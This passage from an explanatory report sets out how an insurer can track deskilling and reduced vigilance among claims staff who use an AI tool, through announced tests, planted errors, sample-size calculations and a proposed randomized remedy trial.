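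| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Unaided ability | Score on 25 claims without AI, in a test announced in advance |
| Self-judgment | Each person's estimate of their score, before they see the result |
| Errors caught in normal work | Share of 10 planted wrong decisions per person that they correct |
| Correct decisions overruled | Senior staff recheck a random sample of overruled decisions |
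| Effort | Time per claim, and share of claims in which the person opens the file |

The insurer can take the first two measures before it introduces the AI, and should start the others in the first month of use. It should tell the team that it plants errors in some claims, but not which ones, and it must remove these errors before they reach customers.

A falling score on an announced test suggests lost skill, which calls for more practice. If people still do well on the test but catch fewer planted errors, they are probably paying less attention or hesitating to overrule the AI, so feedback on those errors would make more sense than extra practice.

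The number of test cases determines how small a decline the insurer can detect. If the share of correct answers falls from *p₁* to *p₂* and each test has *n* cases, the smallest decline it is likely to detect is roughly

p₁ − p₂ = 2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real decline of this size at the usual 5% significance level. For a team that starts at 80% correct:

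| Cases in each test | Example | Smallest decline likely to be detected |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | One person | 36 points |
| 100 | One person, very long test | 18 points |
| 300 | 12 people, 25 claims each | 10 points |
| 600 | 12 people, 50 claims each | 7 points |
| 1,200 | 48 people, 25 claims each | 5 points |

The insurer can therefore detect a moderate decline across the team, but only a very large one in a single person. By the standard Kumar and colleagues used, someone who starts with 20 correct answers out of 25 would have to drop to about 14 before the change counted as reliable, so nobody should lose their job over a drop to 17.

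Planted errors give a less precise measure. With 10 per person, the team sees 120 in each round. If it catches half of them at first, the insurer could probably detect a decline of about 18 percentage points.

Testing every three months is a reasonable start. If a claim takes ten minutes, 25 claims take each person about four hours. More frequent tests would find a problem sooner, but they take more time and cause more false alarms. Even with four tests a year, there is up to a 10% chance that at least one will show a significant decline when nothing has changed. After a bad result, the insurer should retest the team with new claims before changing anyone's work.

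The insurer could also test a remedy by randomly choosing six people to spend one day a week without AI and comparing how the two halves of the team change. But with only 150 test cases per group, the comparison would reliably detect a benefit only if the remedy prevented a decline of about 19 points or more. To detect a benefit of 10 points, the insurer would need about 44 people in total, and probably more, since some people lose skills faster than others. Maier and colleagues, who tested each person on only six problems, planned for 139 people per group to detect a difference of about the same size.
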